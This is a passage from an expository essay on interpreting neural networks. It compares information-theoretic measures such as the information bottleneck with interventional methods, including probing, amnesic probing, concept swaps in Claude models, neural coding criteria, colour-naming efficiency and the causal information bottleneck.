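Silencing the units of the third network one at a time hides its dependence on U1 and U2, as happened with the duplicate units in the adding network. Flipping one unit does change the output here, because the flipped unit cancels the other. But if the output were a majority vote among three copies of A, flipping one copy would change nothing.

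Observational data are enough to detect this kind of redundancy. U1 and U2 each carry 1 bit about A, but together they still carry only 1 bit, so their information about A overlaps completely. An experimenter who measured this first would know to intervene on both at once.

No change to U3 affects any of the three outputs, so someone who studied only those outputs would consider it idle. But the layer still stores B, and anyone who attached a second output to U3 could read it. This matters when the input is private, because stored information can leak whether or not the model's answer depends on it. Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated a service that reveals only a model's 20 highest logits, as many commercial services do. A probe could use these logits to estimate the number of background objects in a picture with an average error of 1.55, compared with 2.00 for the baseline, even though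 none of the questions were about that number. On two tasks, probes trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance.

### Encoding what a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained networks contain anything like U3 by making a property useless for a task and checking whether networks encoded it anyway. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left nearly 70,000 training pairs. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

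Ravichander and colleagues then trained probes to tell past from present tense using each network's representation of a sentence. The test sentences used verbs that were not in the probes' training sentences, so a probe could not succeed by memorising verbs. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and whether the object was. The table gives probe accuracies for one network design, which averages its activity over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

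| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Varied, random word vectors | Constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Holding a property constant made almost no difference. Most of the information came from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The networks in the first two columns started with vectors already trained on a large body of text. Those in the last two started with random vectors, and accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. So a probe may detect information that came from earlier training rather than from training on the present task.

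This is good evidence that high probe accuracy does not mean the task needs the property. It is weaker evidence that the networks did not use the property, because nobody changed the tense information inside a network to see whether its answers changed. Some present-tense pairs also probably remained in the data, because the automatic tense labels used for the sorting agreed with an established set on only 89% of sentences.

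In a cleaner test, Ravichander and colleagues had a network decide whether two strings started with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect c with accuracy well above chance, although c was irrelevant to the task. When they gave the network fewer hidden units, it did the task equally well but the probe became less accurate. The narrower layer seems to have acted somewhat like a penalty on I(X;T), although the number of units does not directly measure that quantity.

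### Removing a property and watching the output

Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activity.
2. Remove the directions in the activity that the probe relies on.
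3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the remaining activity to the model's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Because the procedure keeps searching until it finds nothing more, it also handles duplicates. In the third toy network, it would remove both copies of A and the output would fail, while removing B would not harm the output.

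Deleting any large part of the activity might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of words correctly. The figures in brackets in the probe column are the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
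|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

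Probes easily found phrase boundaries, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from removal, though six is too few to estimate a correlation well.

The result for grammatical relations is less convincing than the fall from 94% to 7% suggests. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers, which left little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct grammatical relation again and retrained the last step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed other information too. For the other five properties, accuracy recovered to near or above its original level.

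The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In the experiment above, the model could see the word it had to predict, which is why it scored 94%. With the word hidden, it scored 57.7% before anything was removed. Removing the directions for phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points and removing those for phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The model may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when it has to work out a word from its context.

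Even a result of exactly zero would apply only from the layer where the removal happened onward. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have already used the phrase boundaries. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later part of the network that combined units non-linearly might still recover the property.

### Reading a word from a language model and swapping it

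Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a more precise version of this test on several Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary and each layer, they calculated the direction in the activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They read the activity by checking which words' directions were most active, and intervened by swapping the amounts of activity along two words' directions while leaving the rest unchanged.

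In one prompt, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model's direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped that direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

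Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer. If the concept swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

They next asked how much of a concept's representation has a causal effect. For each intermediate concept, they built a probe independently of the word directions by averaging the activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split the probe into a combination of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word directions accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance.

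| What they swapped, over 90 prompts | Answer changed to match the new concept |
|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's word directions held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the activity that distinguished one concept from another therefore had little influence on the answer, and a smaller part accounted for much of the influence. A probe that used the whole pattern would not reveal the difference between the two parts.

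Another experiment comes close to showing a variable that can be decoded but isn't used. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model short passages in languages such as Spanish, without naming the language, and tested it on four kinds of task. The direction for the language's name was active about equally often in all four. They then swapped the true language for another throughout the question.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after exchanging Spanish for French |
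|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. From the readings alone, a researcher could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the model uses the word direction for "Spanish" whenever it continues a Spanish text. That direction resembles U1 in the network whose output copies U2. The model still uses information about the language when it continues the passage, since it could hardly write Spanish otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these tasks use the same information by another route. One possible route is the passage itself, because the swap changed only the activity at the question's words.

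The method can also miss a variable that the model uses. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, which requires tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the readings, and swapping the directions that correspond to numbers did not move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping their directions changed the answer from 46 to 65. Failing to find a variable with one kind of reading is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

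These experiments used only eight passages for languages and eleven for line lengths. The method also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single token. In a broader test of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps failed most often for numbers, which the model may represent in some other form.

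### Information that guides an animal's choice

Neuroscientists face the same problem with spikes. An experimenter may be able to tell what an animal saw from either the exact time of a spike or the number of spikes in a longer window. But the cells that receive the spikes may respond only to the number. They may also be unable to use the timing, because it is informative only relative to when the stimulus appeared. The experimenter knows that time, but the brain may have no signal for it.

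In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (2017), Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues propose that a feature of neural activity should count as part of the neural code only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that information to choose what to do. Their example is an animal that earns a reward by moving left when it sees green and right when it sees blue. A feature carries sensory information if it helps to predict the colour, and choice information if it helps to predict the movement.

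A feature that carries only sensory information does not guide the choice, and one that carries only choice information may influence the movement but cannot make it more accurate. Panzeri and colleagues point out that even when a feature carries both kinds of information, the animal may not use it.

Suppose a neuron fires one or two spikes for green and three or four for blue, with the two counts in each pair equally likely. The rest of the brain moves the animal left after an odd number of spikes and right after an even number. The number of spikes provides 1 bit about the colour and 1 bit about the choice. Yet the animal chooses correctly only half the time, because the brain applies the wrong rule to the spikes. Only information that passes from the stimulus to the activity and then from the activity to the choice helps the animal do the task. Panzeri and colleagues call this information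 the intersection.

An experimenter can rule out some candidates even without intervening. If an animal chooses correctly 90% of the time, any feature that perfectly reflects the colour carries 0.531 bits of information about the choice, whether or not the animal uses it. The experimenter should therefore compare trials with the same stimulus. If a feature varies from one green trial to the next and the choice varies with it, the colour cannot explain why they vary together.

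Noise makes this comparison possible, and it would also help with the toy networks. Suppose U1 and U2 each copy A with an independent 10% chance of error. They are still equally informative about A, but the first network's output matches U1 every time and U2 only 82% of the time. Among inputs with the same A, the output varies with U1 and is unrelated to U2.

If both units made their errors on the same occasions, we would again be unable to distinguish them from the record. Shared errors are a serious possibility in brains, where one group of cells often sends signals to another and changes in attention can affect many cells together. Panzeri and colleagues note that a population of cells with no influence on the task may still contain information about the task, received from a population that does influence it.

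Their final step is therefore to alter the feature directly, for instance with light, and see whether the choice changes. A change in performance alone is not enough, because some populations are permissive, meaning they affect how well an animal performs without supplying any information about the stimulus. For example, silencing cells that keep the animal attentive would make it worse at telling green from blue even if those cells responded identically to both. It would be more convincing if producing the "green" pattern on a blue trial sent the animal left.

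Panzeri and colleagues propose a standard of evidence, which they illustrate with simulated responses rather than a finding about a particular brain area. *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* (2025) applies a similar standard to spike-timing codes, requiring both a correlation and a causal relationship before a candidate counts as established.

### Relabelling a layer

Flipping U1 and U2 together is a reversible relabelling, so the layer still carries 1 bit of information about the target. But all three toy networks now get every answer wrong, and their outputs would be right again only if the weights after the layer changed to match.

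One can rearrange a layer's units without changing the network's output by changing those weights to match. Suppose we replace U1 and U3 in the first network with V1 = U1 + U3 and V2 = U1 − U3, and let the output be half of V1 + V2. The network still computes A, and the layer's position in the information plane does not change. But U1 provided 1 bit about A and nothing about B, while V1 and V2 each provide half a bit about A and half a bit about B. A researcher studying single units would describe the two versions quite differently.

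Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treat a whole layer as one variable because of this invariance. They acknowledge that it also prevents mutual information from distinguishing a simple rule from an essentially random one with the same balance of labels, when both rules assign a definite label to each of a finite set of inputs. They get around this by making the labels near a rule's boundary uncertain, so that the label probabilities reflect the rule's shape.

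They had a different reason for suggesting that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless. They expected an enormous number of different networks to perform a task almost equally well, and they found little correlation between the incoming weights of different neurons in a layer. A neuron's role would then depend on chance during training.

The premise is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong. Whether a network comes to rely on U1 or U2 may be an accident of training, but it is still a fact about the trained network, and anyone who wants to repair that network or predict how it will fail needs to know it. The argument does give a good reason not to expect a neuron in the same position in another network to have the same role.

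Later results support the more limited claim that single neurons can be a poor unit of description without being meaningless. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, directions that combine many neurons captured the answer position better than selected neurons did, but swapping selected neurons still gave the predicted answer most of the time.

Gurnee and colleagues define each direction by its effect on later words, so the directions do not depend on individual neurons. If someone rotated a layer's activity and corrected the later weights to match, the directions would rotate too, and the swaps would have the same effects as before. This definition therefore keeps some of the invariance that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wanted, and still identifies the part of a layer that influences the output.

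A test for whether a network implements an algorithm can't allow every reversible relabelling of the network's states, since Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is almost uninformative without restrictions. Reversible relabelling doesn't change the amount of information, because information theory measures only what an observer with unlimited ability could recover. To claim that a network stores a particular concept in a particular place, researchers have to restrict the relabellings they allow and justify that restriction separately.

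### Equal outputs with different measured information

Saxe and colleagues raised the reverse problem, that rescaling a network's weights can change the measured information without changing the output. The simplest example is a linear network with one hidden unit, whose activity is w₁X and whose output is w₂w₁X. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten leaves the output the same. If X is Gaussian with variance 1 and the analyst assumes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured information is ½ log₂(1 + 100w₁²) bits, which increases under this rescaling.

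| w₁ | w₂ | Output | Measured I(X;T) | Change in output when someone adds 1 to the hidden activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | X | 0.5 bits | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | X | 3.3 bits | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | X | 6.6 bits | 0.1 |

All three networks make the same errors on any data, so the differences in measured information cannot explain differences in how well they perform.

Multiplying the activity by ten can be undone, so it should not affect mutual information. It does here because the assumed noise stays the same size while the activity grows. If the noise were real, the networks would no longer be equivalent, because w₂ would also multiply the noise, giving it a standard deviation at the output of 1 in the first row, 0.1 in the second and 0.01 in the third. The figures in bits would then reflect real differences in how accurately each network's output follows its input.

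The effects of some interventions also depend on scale, as the last column shows. Adding 1 to the hidden activity is a large change for a unit whose values are usually around 0.1 and a small one if they are usually around 10. Activation patching avoids this problem. Copying in the activity from an input of 2 makes the output 2 in all three networks, whatever the weights.

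## What kind of explanation a compression account gives

Mutual information does not show which parts of a layer produce the output. So if describing a system as compressing its input explains anything, it explains something other than how those parts work. Whether it explains anything is harder to settle because people use "compression" to mean two different things.

### A compressed input and a short description

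A system compresses its input X when its representation T stores little information about X. Someone explaining the system compresses it by finding a short description that is enough to reproduce or predict what the system does. The bottleneck objective measures the first kind of compression, using I(X;T), and does not include the length of a description of the system.

The amount of information a layer stores about its input can differ greatly from the amount needed to describe the layer's rule. Suppose someone labels each of the 4,096 binary patterns from the 2017 experiment by tossing a coin, and a layer outputs the label. The layer stores at most 1 bit about its input, but describing its rule generally takes about 4,096 bits, one for each pattern. A layer that copies its input stores all 12 bits, but "copy the input" fully describes its rule.

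Researchers who study how to explain artificial networks usually mean compression by the explainer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with finding regularities that shorten a description. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's positions. They add that brevity is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also want the intermediate steps of an explanation to match the network's activity at each layer, so a short description that only gives the right outputs would fail.

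Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply description length to the features that sparse autoencoders find. Rewarding sparsity alone favours an enormous list of features with very few active at a time, so they look instead for the features that allow the shortest accurate description of the activity. On handwritten digits, the best features represented substantial line segments, rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. This method describes T, and the description could be short whether or not the network had discarded much of X. It could also include features that have no effect on the output.

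Researchers can also use the bottleneck to analyze a system, as when neuroscientists used it to sort a fly neuron's spike patterns into groups. The rest of this section is mostly about the more ambitious claim that the system's own code is nearly optimal.

### Salmon's statistical relevance and "causal states"

The philosopher Wesley Salmon arrived at a similar way of grouping inputs decades before the bottleneck, while working on a theory of explanation. Carl Hempel had held that we explain an event by showing that general laws and the circumstances gave us reason to expect it. A familiar counterexample is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. A true generalisation about the pills implies that he won't, but the pills do not explain why.

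In *Statistical Explanation and Statistical Relevance* (1971), Salmon proposed that an explanation should instead list the factors that change the probability of the outcome. This excludes the pills, because a man's chance of pregnancy is zero with or without them. The explanation also gives the resulting probability, which can be low.

Suppose a hospital records whether each patient took a drug and whether they have brown or blue eyes, and the four combinations are equally common. Whatever their eye colour, 80% of those who took the drug recover, compared with 40% of the others. Salmon's method divides the patients by every recorded factor and then merges the groups with the same chance of recovery. The two groups that remain form what he called the statistical relevance basis.

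In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) showed that the bottleneck gives the same groups when β grows without limit. At very high β, the first bottleneck equation assigns an input only to a group whose prediction matches the input's own p(y|x). Merging inputs with identical predictions still lowers the complexity term. In the hospital example, merging them reduces complexity from 2 bits to 1 and keeps all 0.125 bits of information about recovery.

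At a finite β, the bottleneck can also discard relevant factors. When β is below about 6 in this example, the best code puts all four kinds of patient in one group, so it discards even the drug. Salmon's basis doesn't allow this loss. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the bottleneck's linear tradeoff and its particular β ad hoc choices, acceptable for compressing data but less suitable for describing a natural process. They also caution that the bottleneck's iterative algorithm may not remain valid in the limit, although the groups themselves are clear.

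Their other comparison is with computational mechanics, a framework for finding the simplest model that predicts a process as well as possible. Its "causal states" group together histories that give the same probabilities for every future. In the earlier example of wet and dry days, a record of any length belongs to one of two causal states, depending only on the last day's weather. When a system's output depends only on its current input, the causal states group inputs by p(y|x), exactly as Salmon's basis does.

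This definition doesn't involve setting a variable. Suppose the drug is useless, and doctors gave it mostly to patients with milder illness. The hospital's records could look the same, with the same two causal states, but giving the drug to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 60%. If the hospital also recorded severity, and severity accounted for the whole difference, Salmon's method would drop the drug as irrelevant. But the method can't correct for an unrecorded common cause. It also can't determine the direction of causation, because the three causal graphs for the barometer have the same joint distribution and therefore the same statistical relevance basis.

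Salmon came to accept that statistics alone were not enough for an explanation. In *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), he treated statistical relevance relations as a starting point that causal processes and their interactions must explain. He identified a causal process by its ability to carry a mark. A scratch on a moving car stays with the car, but if a bump in the road distorts the car's shadow, the shadow recovers its shape as soon as it passes the bump. This criterion is already close to a test by intervention, since it concerns what happens later if someone changes the process at one point.

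Shalizi and Crutchfield recommend causal states for representing the causal structure of a natural process. This use requires an assumption that isn't part of the definition of causal states, such as the absence of hidden common causes. If an experimenter chooses the inputs at random, that assumption is unnecessary because p(y|x) and p(y|do(x)) are equal. If Y is a network's output, each group then contains inputs that have the same effect on that output, but the groups do not show how the network produces the effect.

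### Explaining why a system has its code

A defender of compression accounts can accept all this and reply that "how does it work?" is the wrong question to ask of them. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes this case for efficient coding. She is answering the philosopher David Kaplan, for whom a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism and its equations to causal relations between them. Applied to the bottleneck, her defence has four premises:

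1. Knowing how a system works does not settle why it works that way.
2. From the input statistics, the noise and the task, one can calculate the best code, and the real code resembles it.
3. Some process, such as evolution, development or short-term adaptation, tends to move the code towards the best one, so a different environment would have produced a different code.
4. On Woodward's account, a relation explains an outcome if it correctly describes how the outcome would change under interventions, and one can intervene on an environment.

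An interventionist should then accept the optimality account as an explanation. It concerns changes to the system's surroundings instead of its parts.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Chirimuuta borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which hormones explain how men and women come to differ in build. But someone who asks why they differ may want to know what the difference is for, and more detail about hormones will not answer that question.

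Her main example is a type of cell in the visual cortex that responds best to a small patch of stripes. A formula called a Gabor function describes this pattern. The function's parameters do not stand for any parts of a neuron, so by Kaplan's standard it only describes the data. But the pattern also minimizes the joint uncertainty about where a stimulus is and how finely striped it is. If the animal needed to know only where things were, one would expect the cells to respond to a different pattern. With the optimality account, one can therefore say what would have happened under other conditions, as Woodward requires.

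The argument depends most on the third premise, because changing an environment always changes the best code but not necessarily the code the system uses. A retina with a fixed filter would respond to a new kind of motion in the same way as before. Chirimuuta says that an efficient coding explanation does not have to specify the process that improves the code. That seems a reasonable division of labour, but somebody has to show that such a process exists. The fly's motion-sensitive neuron is one of the better cases, since it rescales its response when an experimenter changes the range of speeds.

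In *Explanation in Computational Neuroscience* (2018), Chirimuuta argues that some efficient coding explanations resemble non-causal explanations in physics and biology. A bottleneck account seems to have both causal and non-causal elements. An experimenter can intervene on the distribution p(x,y), but not on the mathematical fact that no code lies above the information curve for a given p(x,y).

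### Colour names in 111 languages

*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tests the second premise in unusual detail. It uses a survey in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, along with similar data for English. The number of main colour terms ranges from about three in some languages to eleven in English.

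In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. Y is the colour itself, X is the speaker's mental representation of it, and T is the word. X is slightly blurred, so it is a bell-shaped distribution around one chip in a standard model of colour perception. A language with one word for everything would have zero complexity but give the listener no information about the colour, while one with a separate word for every chip would be as informative as possible but very complex.

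For each language, they chose the β at which it came closest to optimal. They then measured its efficiency loss, which is the gap between the language's L and the lowest possible L, divided by β. They also compared the language's whole naming pattern with the optimal one, on a scale from 0 (equivalent) to 1 (unrelated). The table gives averages over languages.

| Assumptions | β | Efficiency loss (bits) | Difference in naming pattern |
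|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Every chip equally common in conversation | 1.06 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Frequencies based on photographs | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Less perceptual blur | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Much more perceptual blur | 1.77 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Earlier theory that counts words | – | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A small loss would mean little if every sensible naming system had one, so Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language's system by shifting all its colour categories together around the colour circle. This keeps the number and arrangement of the categories but moves them to different colours. In 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than every variant.

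The optimal systems also have soft boundaries, as real ones do. The earlier theory predicts hard boundaries. It does about as well as the bottleneck when the comparison uses only the most common name for each chip, but the bottleneck better predicts how far speakers disagree. For example, Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main colour categories, but blue is well established only in Dyimini. The bottleneck places Agarabi at a slightly lower β, where the blue category is just emerging.

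As β increases, the optimal categories split one after another, roughly in the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the evolution of colour terms. The one clear failure is that the model predicts yellow among the very first categories, but the languages with the fewest terms have black, white and red. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be slightly suboptimal, since they are still close to the curve. That may be right, but it also means that a language can be near the curve without having the predicted categories.

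They interpret a β just above 1 as a slight preference for accuracy over simplicity, but the fitted β is better understood as a position along the information curve than as a measurement of what speakers value. It also depends on the assumed blur, and rises to 1.77 in the table when the blur is much greater. At a β of 1.03, the curve has a slope of 0.97, so each extra bit of complexity provides almost a full bit about the colour. This is close to the case in which X determines Y, where a long stretch of the curve has a slope of 1. Here, tiny changes in β correspond to large changes in the best code. For example, in a version with a different model of colour perception, β was 1.012 for Culina, an Amazonian language with a fairly simple colour-naming system, and 1.046 for English.

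### What a good fit leaves open

A critic could say that the theory fits because the theorist chose Y or β afterwards. This is a real danger for Y, because a theorist can take any hard grouping of inputs and define Y as the group each input belongs to. The code then keeps everything about Y and stores nothing else, so it is optimal for every β above 1. A claim of optimality therefore has content only if there is an independent reason for the choice of Y.

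In the colour study, Y is the colour the speaker wants to convey, and the distances between colours come from an existing model of perception. Fitting β leaves little room for adjustment, because it sets only one number per language and the naming data cover 330 chips. When Zaslavsky and colleagues chose β only to match each language's complexity, the average loss was still 0.18 bits.

They did use the naming data to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour, but they guarded against circularity by testing the estimate on languages that had not contributed to it. When every colour chip was instead assumed to come up equally often, the real naming system was more efficient than all its shifted variants in 98% of languages, but the table shows a much poorer match to the naming patterns. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the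 bottleneck predicts their particular categories.

Another objection is that very different mechanisms can reach the same optimum. Chirimuuta regards this as an advantage. Normalisation, in which a cell's response is divided by a measure of its neighbours' activity, occurs in many neural systems, including the retina, the auditory cortex and the insect sense of smell. The biological mechanisms differ, and a description of any one would miss what they have in common, which may be that normalisation makes signals less redundant.

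This is a good reply to someone asking why the operation is so widespread, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which drug would restore the operation in a damaged retina. Chirimuuta agrees that mechanistic models are more valuable for such purposes. The same applies to artificial networks. Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that knowing a language model's training objective, architecture and size does not explain how it performs particular tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise exclude explanations by purpose from mechanistic interpretability, though they do not consider them useless.

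The most serious objection is that a system can be nearly optimal for reasons other than efficiency. The shifted variants show that real colour categories are well aligned with human colour perception. That could be because languages that communicate efficiently survive, or because children find certain groups of similar colours easier to learn. Chirimuuta answers that efficient coding research only compares a system with the best possible one and does not assume that the system is optimal. This justifies using the optimum as a benchmark, but the claim that a system has its code because the code is efficient needs evidence about the system's history or how it responds when conditions change.

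In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) simulated neural networks that learned colour names from earlier networks and also used the names to communicate. The resulting naming systems were efficient by the bottleneck's standard and similar to human ones. This makes the third premise more plausible for language, although a simulation cannot show that real languages developed this way.

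Research on colour words also lacks evidence about what happens when conditions change. Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that people need to talk about any given colour equally often in every language, and left differences between cultures for later work. If a community's needs changed and its colour words then moved towards the new optimum, that would support the causal claim much more directly than another good fit.

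Researchers can run this kind of experiment on artificial networks. When engineers train a network with a penalty on I(X;T), they know pressure to compress helped shape its representation. For a network trained without that penalty, they can change the task or the data, retrain it and check whether T changes as the bottleneck predicts. The experiment with strings of letters in the previous section comes close to this test. An optimal code would have dropped the irrelevant letter c, but a probe could still detect it in the trained network.

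## Methods that combine compression with intervention

Because the information bottleneck can't distinguish a cause of Y from something that is only correlated with Y, several researchers have built interventions into it or into closely related measures. Some replace the term for Y, some change how often each input occurs, and others add noise to parts of a network.

### Replacing the target term

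Simoes and colleagues proposed the causal information bottleneck, which keeps the complexity term and changes the other one:

L = I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)).

The new term is the causal information gain from the barometer example, now applied to T:

I_c(Y|do(T)) = H(Y) − Σ p*(t) H(Y|do(T=t)),

where the sum runs over the values of T, and p*(t) is the probability that the experimenter sets T to t. They had introduced this measure in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023). Unlike mutual information, the gain runs in one direction only. If setting the air pressure makes the weather less uncertain, setting the weather cannot make the pressure less uncertain.

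The gain can be negative. Suppose one position of a switch keeps a lamp on and the other makes it flicker at random. In ordinary use the switch always stays in the first position, so H(Y) is zero. If someone sets the switch to each position half the time, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the gain is −0.5 bits.

T is a summary that the analyst computes from X, so it has no needle that anyone could push. Simoes and colleagues therefore define setting T to t as setting X to one of the inputs that t stands for, with probabilities

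p*(x|t) = p(t|x) p*(x) / Σ p(t|x′) p*(x′),

where the sum runs over all inputs x′. They make p*(x) uniform, so that every input is equally likely before the choice of t. The effect on Y is then the average of p(y|do(x)) with these weights.

If the barometer's reading is the summary T and the pressure is X, do(T = low) now means setting the pressure to low with probability 0.95 and to high with probability 0.05. A storm then follows 86% of the time, compared with 50% when someone pushed the needle, because the same notation describes a different experiment. Likewise, setting a network's layer in this sense means presenting another input without touching the layer itself. The causal bottleneck therefore can't show which of two duplicate units drives the output.

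Calculating p(y|do(x)) from observations requires some causal knowledge. Simoes and colleagues assume that the data include a backdoor set Z, which accounts for every association between X and Y except the one that X itself produces. Then

p(y|do(t)) = Σ p(z) Σ p(y|x,z) p*(x|t),

where the outer sum runs over z and the inner one over x.

In the hospital example, suppose half the patients have a mild illness, and 85% of mild cases and 35% of severe ones recover, with or without the drug. If 90% of those who took the drug were mild cases and 90% of those who did not were severe, the recorded recovery rates are 80% and 40%. With severity as Z, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 60% for both groups. The gain is therefore zero, and the causal bottleneck stores nothing about the drug at any β, while the ordinary bottleneck does once β is high enough.

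### Three experiments on known causes

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated systems. The recovery rates are for the limit in which β grows without bound.

| Experiment | True grouping of the inputs | Common cause of X and Y | Causal bottleneck found it | Ordinary bottleneck found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Odd or even | None | 100% of runs | Yes |
| Addition | The sum X₁ + X₂ | W | 98% of runs | No |
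| Mutations in mice | Combined effect on body mass | Strain of mouse | 95% of runs | No |

In the third experiment, either of two mutations adds 1 to body mass, and both together add 4. A third mutation lowers that 4 to 3 but has no effect otherwise, and a fourth does nothing. The third and fourth are more common in the lighter strain. The ordinary bottleneck, limited to four groups, used one for mice with the third and fourth mutations but neither of the first two. About 84% of those mice belong to the lighter strain, so the group helps to predict mass. With only three groups left for the other mice, the ordinary bottleneck merged the groups that would have revealed the third mutation's protective effect. The published equations imply that its code keeps only about 0.003 bits more information about body mass than the true grouping does.

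The failure on addition is harder to explain. There Y = W + (X₁ + X₂)N, where N is 0 or 1 with equal probability and W is 0 or 3. When W is 3, X₂ = 1 forces X₁ to be 1 as well. Observing X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1 therefore reveals that W is 0, although setting them to those values does not change W. Simoes and colleagues report that the ordinary bottleneck separated this input from X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, which has the same effect on Y. But according to their equations, grouping inputs by their sum keeps 0.610 bits about Y, while the reported grouping keeps only 0.532. The sum should also score better on the ordinary objective here, so the search may have stopped at a local optimum. If a fourth group were available, the ordinary bottleneck would separate the two inputs, but separating them would not improve the causal bottleneck's score.

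All three recovery rates were measured with no weight on the complexity term, and T had exactly as many values as the true grouping had groups. The rates show that the method can find groups of inputs with equal effects, but they provide little evidence about the tradeoff with compression. For intermediate β there was no known right answer, and Simoes and colleagues checked only that the gain never fell as β rose.

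In this limit the method gives the same groups as causal feature learning, an earlier approach by Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt. Causal feature learning puts two inputs in the same class when p(y|do(x)) is the same for both. One application reduced detailed maps of sea surface temperature to large-scale patterns that affect the wind, such as El Niño. Salmon's statistical relevance basis groups inputs in the same way but uses p(y|x), so the two groupings agree when X and Y have no common cause. The causal bottleneck can also merge inputs whose effects are similar but not identical.

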